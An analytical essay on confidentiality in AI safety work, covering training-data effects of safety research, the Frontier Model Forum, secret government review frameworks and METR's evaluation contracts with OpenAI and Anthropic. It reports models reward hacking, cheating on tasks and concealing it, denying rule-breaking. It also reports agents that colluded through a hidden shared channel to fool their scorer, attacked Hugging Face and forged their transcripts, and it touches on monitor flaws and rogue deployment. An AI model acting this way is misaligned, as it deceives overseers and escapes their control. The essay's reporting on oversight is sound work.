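Models absorb published safety research. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional company from one of Anthropic's alignment experiments. But a model can remember a paper without being able to defeat the method it describes. In the discussion of *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet* (2022), a reader objected that almost any AI able to do serious damage with the plans could do it without them, while taking the plans offline would badly hurt coordination and recruitment. The objection is weaker for a moderately capable system, which might never guess that a monitoring method existed but be able to evade it after reading about it.

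A different worry is that descriptions of AI misbehaving teach models to misbehave. *Consider keeping your threat models private* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models on artificial documents stating that Claude often reward hacks, meaning that it cheats to get a high score. The largest model's rate of cheating roughly doubled. But Anthropic's standard further training cancelled the increase, and the larger of the two sets of documents contained about 112 million words, far more than a small group of people could write about one danger.

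In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then tested the models on more than 4,000 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The researchers wrote the extra documents to match one set of questions and kept the other set separate.

| Training text | Matched questions | Separate questions |
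|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but this doesn't show that research papers did the harm or that keeping them secret would help, because the filter took out general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines along with safety research. Adding good examples, many of which described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, helped much more. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they didn't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. Models trained without it would probably understand AI less well, and so be worse at alignment research.

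The advantage of the good examples survived further training in this study. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a much smaller effect from the same kind of documents in a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini, that was then trained to reason. Differences remained on questions close to the documents but mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks. On some tests, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on stories of aligned AI. OpenAI used only one type of document and left out its usual safety training, so other mixtures may have stronger effects.

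On this evidence, the fear of teaching models bad behaviour is a poor reason to keep ordinary safety research private. There is a better case for keeping some operational details private. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends privacy for risks that are new to public discussion, very hard to recognise without special knowledge, or exceptionally horrific, and would leave most other discussion public.

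Even for these details, there are alternatives to an NDA. Developers can leave selected material out of their training data, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering large datasets is expensive and prone to error. Filters may miss copies and quotations, and a model that can search the web may find the original. One reader of the 2025 post suggested showing sensitive forum posts only to people who had logged in. That would block simple web crawlers, and researchers could read the posts by opening an account, without giving up the right to publish.

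## The Frontier Model Forum and other closed circles

Nobody built porby's library or Leventov's shared workspace, but the largest AI companies have built something similar for themselves, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is one of the few literal club goods in AI safety, since its members pay for it and use it to exchange safety information that outsiders can't read.

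### Who can join, and for how much

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models, at scale. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside evaluations and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. Members must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

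A developer almost a year behind the leaders might meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability condition, because the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A university or outside evaluator that builds no such model does not meet it. In June 2026 the Forum still had only six members, and neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer was among them.

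The Forum discloses its total income but not the fee each member pays. Its first tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year. Both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 if the four founders paid in the first year and all six members paid in the second. The return also lists $500,000 still owed to the Forum, which could be one late payment. The flat fee is a guess, however.

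Half a million dollars would be trivial for any of these companies, so the real barrier to membership is having to own a frontier model. Each voting member also appoints one director, so the companies that hold the safety information oversee the body that arranges how they share it.

### The 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them:

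- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round its safeguards) or data poisoning (tampering with its training data).
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

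Only members may take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. They don't have to share anything in particular, so a company that finds a serious flaw can apparently keep it to itself. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the arrangement to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

When *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, examined the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, the full text was not public, and the post could not establish how binding it was. In June 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed announcements about the agreement but not the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore can't see how long members must keep a secret, what happens if a member leaks it, or whether a company may use a rival's finding to improve its own products.

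The post also notes that the three categories cover problems but don't appear to cover solutions, such as methods for aligning or controlling a model. A company could warn its rivals that a model had become worryingly autonomous without telling them how it had responded.

### What the members have exchanged

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared some information. Around the time of the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other members to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last item suggests that members do share some solutions.

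The Forum said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it did not say how many reports there had been or give an example of a flaw that a company fixed because a rival had warned it. The Forum runs the exchange with money from the companies that use it, so it has good reason to describe it favourably. The update is decent evidence that members share information, but it does little to show that sharing makes their models safer.

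The exchange that journalists have described in most detail is about distillation, and it concerns competition as much as safety. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese developers who distilled their models in violation of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

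Distillation raises a real safety concern. Meserole told Congress that it transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its makers release it openly. But US officials also estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Under the test in the first section, only the danger to the public counts in favour of secrecy.

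Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and according to the Hindustan Times' sources, uncertainty about those limits was holding back the exchange of information on distillation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance, which is reasonable because a company may otherwise hesitate to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw. But when the leading firms in a market exchange information about cheaper competitors, the public has good reason to want someone independent to review what they share.

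The Frontier Model Forum makes some of its work public. In autumn 2026 it released a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Anyone may comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum could publish the method because it doesn't contain a working jailbreak.

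The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that AI companies and philanthropists paid for. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of practical virology. Although this material is also sensitive, companies, regulators, and academics working on AI and biology can use it, a much wider group than the agreement's six signatories.

### Six readers or everybody?

A company may tell its competitors things that it would never publish. Its lawyers and press officers have less to fear from a private warning than from a public paper that journalists can quote. The other members can also share information in return, which the public can't.

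The argument works best for a new, unfixed jailbreak, because attackers need the exact details and the developers whose models have the flaw can do the most with them. Once the developers have fixed it, most of the danger is gone and they could publish the jailbreak for other researchers to learn from. In its May 2026 brief on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommended learning from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience sharing information about threats.

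A small circle is also easier to keep secure. By Conjecture's method, six organisations that are each 99% reliable have a 94% chance of keeping a secret, compared with 13% for 200 such organisations.

A smaller developer outside the Forum gets no warning if its model has a flaw that members have told each other about, even though it may have fewer staff to find the flaw itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that academics and other outside researchers have to guess what the companies are working on, and may neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is dealing with it. The Forum reduces this guesswork only among its members. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

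Secrecy is hardest to justify for capabilities of concern, because the people who need to prepare for them mostly work outside the Forum. In his testimony, Meserole said that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks. He also argued that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, announced that April, followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years, and that if policymakers were caught off guard, they should treat it as a wake-up call. By then the Forum's members had been able to share this sort of information privately for more than a year. That channel doesn't seem to have prevented the surprise, though secrecy probably didn't cause it, since Meserole drew the trend from public benchmarks and research.

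The effect on outsiders depends largely on whether members share privately in addition to publishing or instead of it. Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's misuse reports also came out publicly, so outsiders lost nothing. If companies start to treat telling five rivals as enough, outsiders will lose papers they would otherwise have read. Outsiders can't tell which is happening. The Forum could make this easier to judge, without helping attackers, by publishing how many reports members share each year, how many lead to a fix and how many later become public.

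Three of the members want to set up another body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in September 2026.

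### The government's wide and narrow circles

The US government has tried several ways to bring outsiders in. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies. Earlier that year the institute had set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including universities and civil-society groups. Members signed cooperative research agreements but didn't need to own a frontier model. A group that large is much better suited to developing shared guidelines and test methods than to sharing details of unfixed jailbreaks.

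In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary process in which companies would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. They then briefed only a handful of companies and told them that the government would not publish it (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

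The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, shared a report naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details of the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of conversations about it. The excluded developers had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having read its rules. A large competitor that had read them could prepare its models and paperwork in advance.

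The White House didn't answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private. It may have wanted to prevent developers from training their models to pass the tests, or attackers from learning what the government doesn't check. But the companies with the most to gain from gaming the review have read the framework. The government could also keep individual test questions secret while publishing who must do what, by when, and what happens if a model fails. Publishing those rules seems to carry little danger, and outside criticism would be very useful. Aya Ibrahim of AI Now objected that without the framework or the results, the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

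In a letter of 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the campaign with the Center for Democracy and Technology, compared the review to banking regulation, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still demanding answers. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is a separate document that promises outside assessment of their safety measures.

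### Rivals testing each other

The smallest of these circles would consist of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for safety problems, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, citing a report by The Information. Each company would query the other's models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and neither would keep the other's data.

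Each company would get access by letting a competitor look for faults in its products. Competitors make good testers in some ways, because they have the skill and a motive to find something embarrassing. But a company may soften its criticism if it expects the rival to test its next model.

The promise not to keep data is meant to stop a company from training its own models on the answers of a rival's model. It may also make the results harder to check. If the testers have to delete the conversations in which a model misbehaved, outside researchers can't later judge whether the testers interpreted them fairly.

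Anthropic and OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Customers and other researchers can use that comparison because it became public. A binding contract could make such tests more regular, but if it let either company block publication, outsiders could learn less than they did from the informal exercise.

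## METR's agreements to test unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic can offer each other models to test, but METR builds no frontier models. In exchange for access, it has mainly provided labour and accepted limits on what it may publish. METR has described many of those limits itself, including some unflattering ones.

### Access without a right to speak

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR grew out of evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent.

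In the first half of 2023, METR's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, under NDA. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR later asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing.

METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's system card, a public document about GPT-4 and its tests, METR received several early versions of the model but not the final one, which could take in more text and solved some problems better. METR also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) to see how capable it could become. OpenAI wrote that METR would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

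The public could learn very little under these terms. A reassuring result would not have shown much about the model OpenAI released, and METR had no right to publish an alarming one. The work did give METR practice, which was useful because its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. But it also gave people a false impression. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that many people in AI safety thought METR had continuing access to unreleased models. As of May 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access since the 2023 tests.

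An NDA is supposed to make deeper access possible by removing one of a company's reasons to refuse it, but it doesn't oblige the company to grant any. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists NDAs among the safeguards that would let companies show evaluators more, making them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also finds that evaluators still tended to get days with a model, not weeks. The evaluator Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

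### OpenAI's right of approval

By 2025, METR was publishing its evaluations of OpenAI's models after OpenAI had reviewed them. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR and OpenAI had removed from the GPT-5 report: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some background about an interim report to OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist". The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, such as that nobody has trained the model to hide an ability. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

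METR explained the legal position more fully in June 2026, when it evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and provided both the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR signed what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

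METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not interfere with METR's judgements about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone, and it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

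An informal understanding works only as long as both sides want it to. Giving a communications team a say is also a little odd if the only aim is to protect technical secrets, since that team's job is to protect the company's image.

OpenAI let METR publish some embarrassing findings. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and it sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. But METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, and said the model fell short of OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI that improves itself. OpenAI had little reason to block a post with that conclusion, so the episode is weak evidence about how it would treat a more critical one.

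### Judging Anthropic's redactions

METR's work for Anthropic's risk reports was different. Anthropic wrote its own case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR criticised it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the report both with and without its redactions. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in public on four points:

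- how much they covered;
- whether the stated reasons were sound;
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's review of the redactions is useful because someone who sees only a blacked-out passage can't tell whether it hides a security measure or an embarrassment, and METR could tell them without revealing the text. METR thought the redactions were reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computation went into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, but it did not publish the estimate.

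METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to make its reasoning look acceptable may also learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. An outsider could not have asked the same question, because METR can't publish Anthropic's checklist answers. METR also wanted to check that the answers were honest by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

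The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and had five redactions. METR raised minor objections to some of them in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR said one of these contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that disclosing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk.

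METR's balancing test treats a company's commercial interests as a reason for secrecy, but the test in the first section does not. Under that stricter test, a passage that is only commercially sensitive should be public even if the benefit of publishing it is small. METR's test is easier to defend as a practical compromise, because a company that expects its trade secrets to become public may stop showing them to evaluators.

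The review covered only the passages that Anthropic had marked. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out other things it had told METR privately. METR dropped some criticisms after Anthropic explained matters privately, and readers see only a label saying so. For instance, METR had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause, which the public never learned. In other places, METR did share private information with readers. It disclosed that Anthropic's experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, which made the model look more capable than it probably was.

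Anthropic could veto the entire review. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which was valuable because people would have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing. METR ended up rewording one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models.

Two months later, Anthropic had the same veto over a much harsher review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met Anthropic's threshold. The system card had already disclosed that five of them first gave more worrying answers and that Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned from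 private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate.

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review. METR published two versions, one written before the corrections it expected Anthropic to make and one that took them into account, so readers can see what changed because of its criticism. It had also published two versions of the previous review, and recommended the earlier one to readers. A company that fixes its errors before publication gets a better report, but without the earlier version outsiders would not know how many errors there were.

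### The Frontier Risk Report as a contract

In late 2025 METR planned to assess whole companies, where it had previously assessed single models, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the trial, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out how it worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
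2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could also have facts removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a near-final draft a week before the planned publication date. The companies could comment but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

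A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its first non-public fact, and METR would not tell anyone.

Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, said the public report was over 300 pages long. METR considered the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, and it was, because nobody at a company could reject a sentence for sounding bad. But a company that controls which facts are released still has some control over how convincing the conclusions are. In a hypothetical case where a company's monitoring misses one serious incident in five and the company won't release that figure, METR could still write that the monitoring has gaps, but readers couldn't tell whether they were trivial or alarming.

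The right to leave silently is the weakest part of the contract. METR acknowledged that any company could have left partway through for any reason. A company could even read METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay. Suppose that eight companies join a future assessment, two have serious problems, and both leave. The public report would describe six companies without serious problems, and nobody outside would know that two of the original eight had them. A company could also threaten to leave while negotiating over the first facts to release.

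Four of the largest developers stayed to the end of the trial, so the damage this time was probably small. Readers still can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused to join, was never invited or left. The process had no established template, so METR may have needed to offer companies an easy way out to get them to start. That excuse will be weaker for a second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

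The terms also did not loosen steadily. OpenAI had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, but it had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post a month later.

| Work | What a company could block | Changes that METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Any disclosure to outsiders | Not applicable, as METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | The whole review | One passage reworded in March, none in May |
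| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Its own non-public facts | Some supporting details removed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol post, June 2026 | Anything that relied on non-public information | None that METR considered a problem |

### What the redaction statement leaves out

The Frontier Risk Report begins with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. If they had removed something important, METR would have had to qualify the statement, much as an accountant qualifies an opinion on a company's books.

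METR decided for itself what counted as important, and called this a subjective judgement. In a footnote it admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not qualified the statement to reflect this. The statement therefore means that METR would have reached the same conclusions without the missing material, but not that readers have seen all the evidence METR found persuasive. A sceptical reader may need the removed details to be convinced.

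According to the same footnote, METR objected to relatively few redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to the public. A customer choosing between two AI models, or an official deciding which company to inspect first, would want to know whose safeguards are worse. Companies would also have more reason to improve if they expected to come last in a public ranking. METR may be right that the companies wouldn't have taken part in one, in which case the public got a less useful report instead of none.

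For its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's accompanying report as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Readers can't see those findings, but they know to be careful with the conclusions.

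### METR's rules for its own staff

METR has six levels of confidentiality, which cover unreleased models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. It starts the name of each document and chat channel with the level. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

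Companies have good reason to want such precautions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an obvious target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 someone stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time a bug exposed some unpublished data from sensitive models, though METR found no sign that the attackers had reached it. METR showed its account of these incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes in response.

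METR limits what its staff may say about developers. Staff may publicly make specific comparisons, such as that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tasks, but only official communications may include blanket statements about the whole field.

The ban on blanket statements has to apply even when a researcher knows of nothing secret. If METR's staff said "nobody is close to this" whenever it was true, their silence at other times would reveal that somebody was. They therefore have to keep quiet in both cases, and the public loses true reassurances as well as true warnings. For example, if a senator claims that no AI can do a week of programming without help, a METR researcher who has watched an unreleased model do it can't correct the senator. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a company has secretly built such a model, a researcher who knows the report is false can't deny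 it.

METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, if they may have inside knowledge of the subject. This protects other traders and prevents leaks, but it removes some of the best-informed forecasts. When staff do comment, listeners may give their comments extra weight because METR sees unreleased models, even though staff must rely on public evidence.

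Confidentiality is less of a problem when METR publishes quickly, because its staff can then discuss what is in the report. The assessment period for the Frontier Risk Report ended on 16 March and METR published on 19 May, so anyone at METR who thought the results were urgent had to wait nine weeks to discuss them openly. After METR published its November 2026 report on Anthropic, its researcher Ajeya Cotra could say openly that she thought the evidence showed Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

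### Whom the evaluations serve

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's plan to place METR's staff inside the company, but most of the criticism also applies to the earlier agreements. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no money from those companies but gets free access to their models. Above all, a company can remove METR whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power.

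Some critics go further and argue that evaluators mainly help the companies, which get expert testing and good publicity and can keep developing their models unless an outsider proves that one is dangerous. These critics think that the companies should have to prove their work is safe, and that evaluators' silence about larger dangers makes the situation look less urgent than it is.

METR accepts a good part of this. It says its evaluations don't provide robust accountability, and it disclosed the silent exits and the softened claims itself. It argues in its defence that access produces facts the public would not otherwise get. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some that went into the Frontier Risk Report: incidents that companies had reported privately, information about the design of their models, and their statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look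 legible. METR concluded from this and other evidence that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR said it could state this without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

The defence is partly convincing. No outsider could have discovered that one employee in Anthropic's survey never answered the question, or prompted the company to recheck how it had trained a model's reasoning. The recheck helped Anthropic as well as the public, so a service to a company can be worth having. METR's evaluations are harder to accept as a check on the companies, because nothing in the terms METR has described obliged a company to delay or change a model in response to METR's findings.

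The contracts had also not been severely tested by June 2026, because no company had been forced to choose between honouring an informal understanding and suppressing a finding that could stop a release. In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, even when it thought the evidence was poor, and it reached a fairly reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR may well have been right each time, and it gave public reasons for its views.

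Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that expert verdicts aren't enough, because the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Even an honest evaluator can leave other researchers unable to check its reasoning or improve its methods.

Reuters reported that Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's findings by October 2026. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic more clearly than before. It still considered the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

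## Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Up to June 2026, companies could prepare for METR's evaluations, because these mostly covered planned releases and the companies' own reports. The next one followed an emergency in July, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. By mid-September both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and they spent the autumn negotiating what that meant.

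### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was on a contract with METR. They expected to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the second visit they asked how OpenAI had put together its data. On the third, after they had pointed out gaps, they received a fuller set of transcripts.

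*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problems. The public could therefore learn how the agents had behaved, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

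The access was good within that scope. OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI staff also answered questions during an unusually busy period. METR took no fee, as usual, but it received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for experiments.

Outsiders learned a lot from the resulting report. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and seems to have been aimed more at finding out how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers. The agents also looked for ways to forge their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts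 the investigators evaluated contained small forgeries. Developers that run many agents on shared software can now check for the same hidden channel, and know not to trust an agent's logs completely.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed to in advance. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each cut. The report opens with the same kind of redaction statement as METR's Frontier Risk Report.

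Some of the cuts are visible in the public version. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The limit on the number of extracts suggests that OpenAI was worried about releasing raw reasoning more than about any particular secret, perhaps because rivals can train models on it. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name for the same stated reason, and readers can't tell why a name would be valuable.

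Critics focused on how little time the investigators had. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the report itself called significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

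The time allowed the investigators to correct a small mistake. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. A two-day inquiry would probably have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but they could not have returned without its invitation.

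The investigators also disclosed a pressure that was not written into any contract. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and they wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims but changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. By contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol post.

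Readers can discount for redactions they know about, but they can do little about a milder adjective that an author chose before anybody asked for it. Wijk and colleagues had a respectable reason for softening their wording, since a report that scares off every other company might leave the public knowing less in the long run. But the same reasoning applies to every future report, and most strongly to reports on the worst incidents, where companies have most to fear from an outsider.

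METR and Redwood did a second project at OpenAI the same summer, on stricter terms. Each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

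There is a good case for keeping the details of an unfixed flaw in a monitoring system private, because an agent or an attacker could use them. That case weakened once OpenAI reported patching the flaws in its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. The risk of misuse never justified the ban on disclosing that passages had been redacted, because knowing that a passage is missing does not help anyone get past a monitor. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

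### The promises of September

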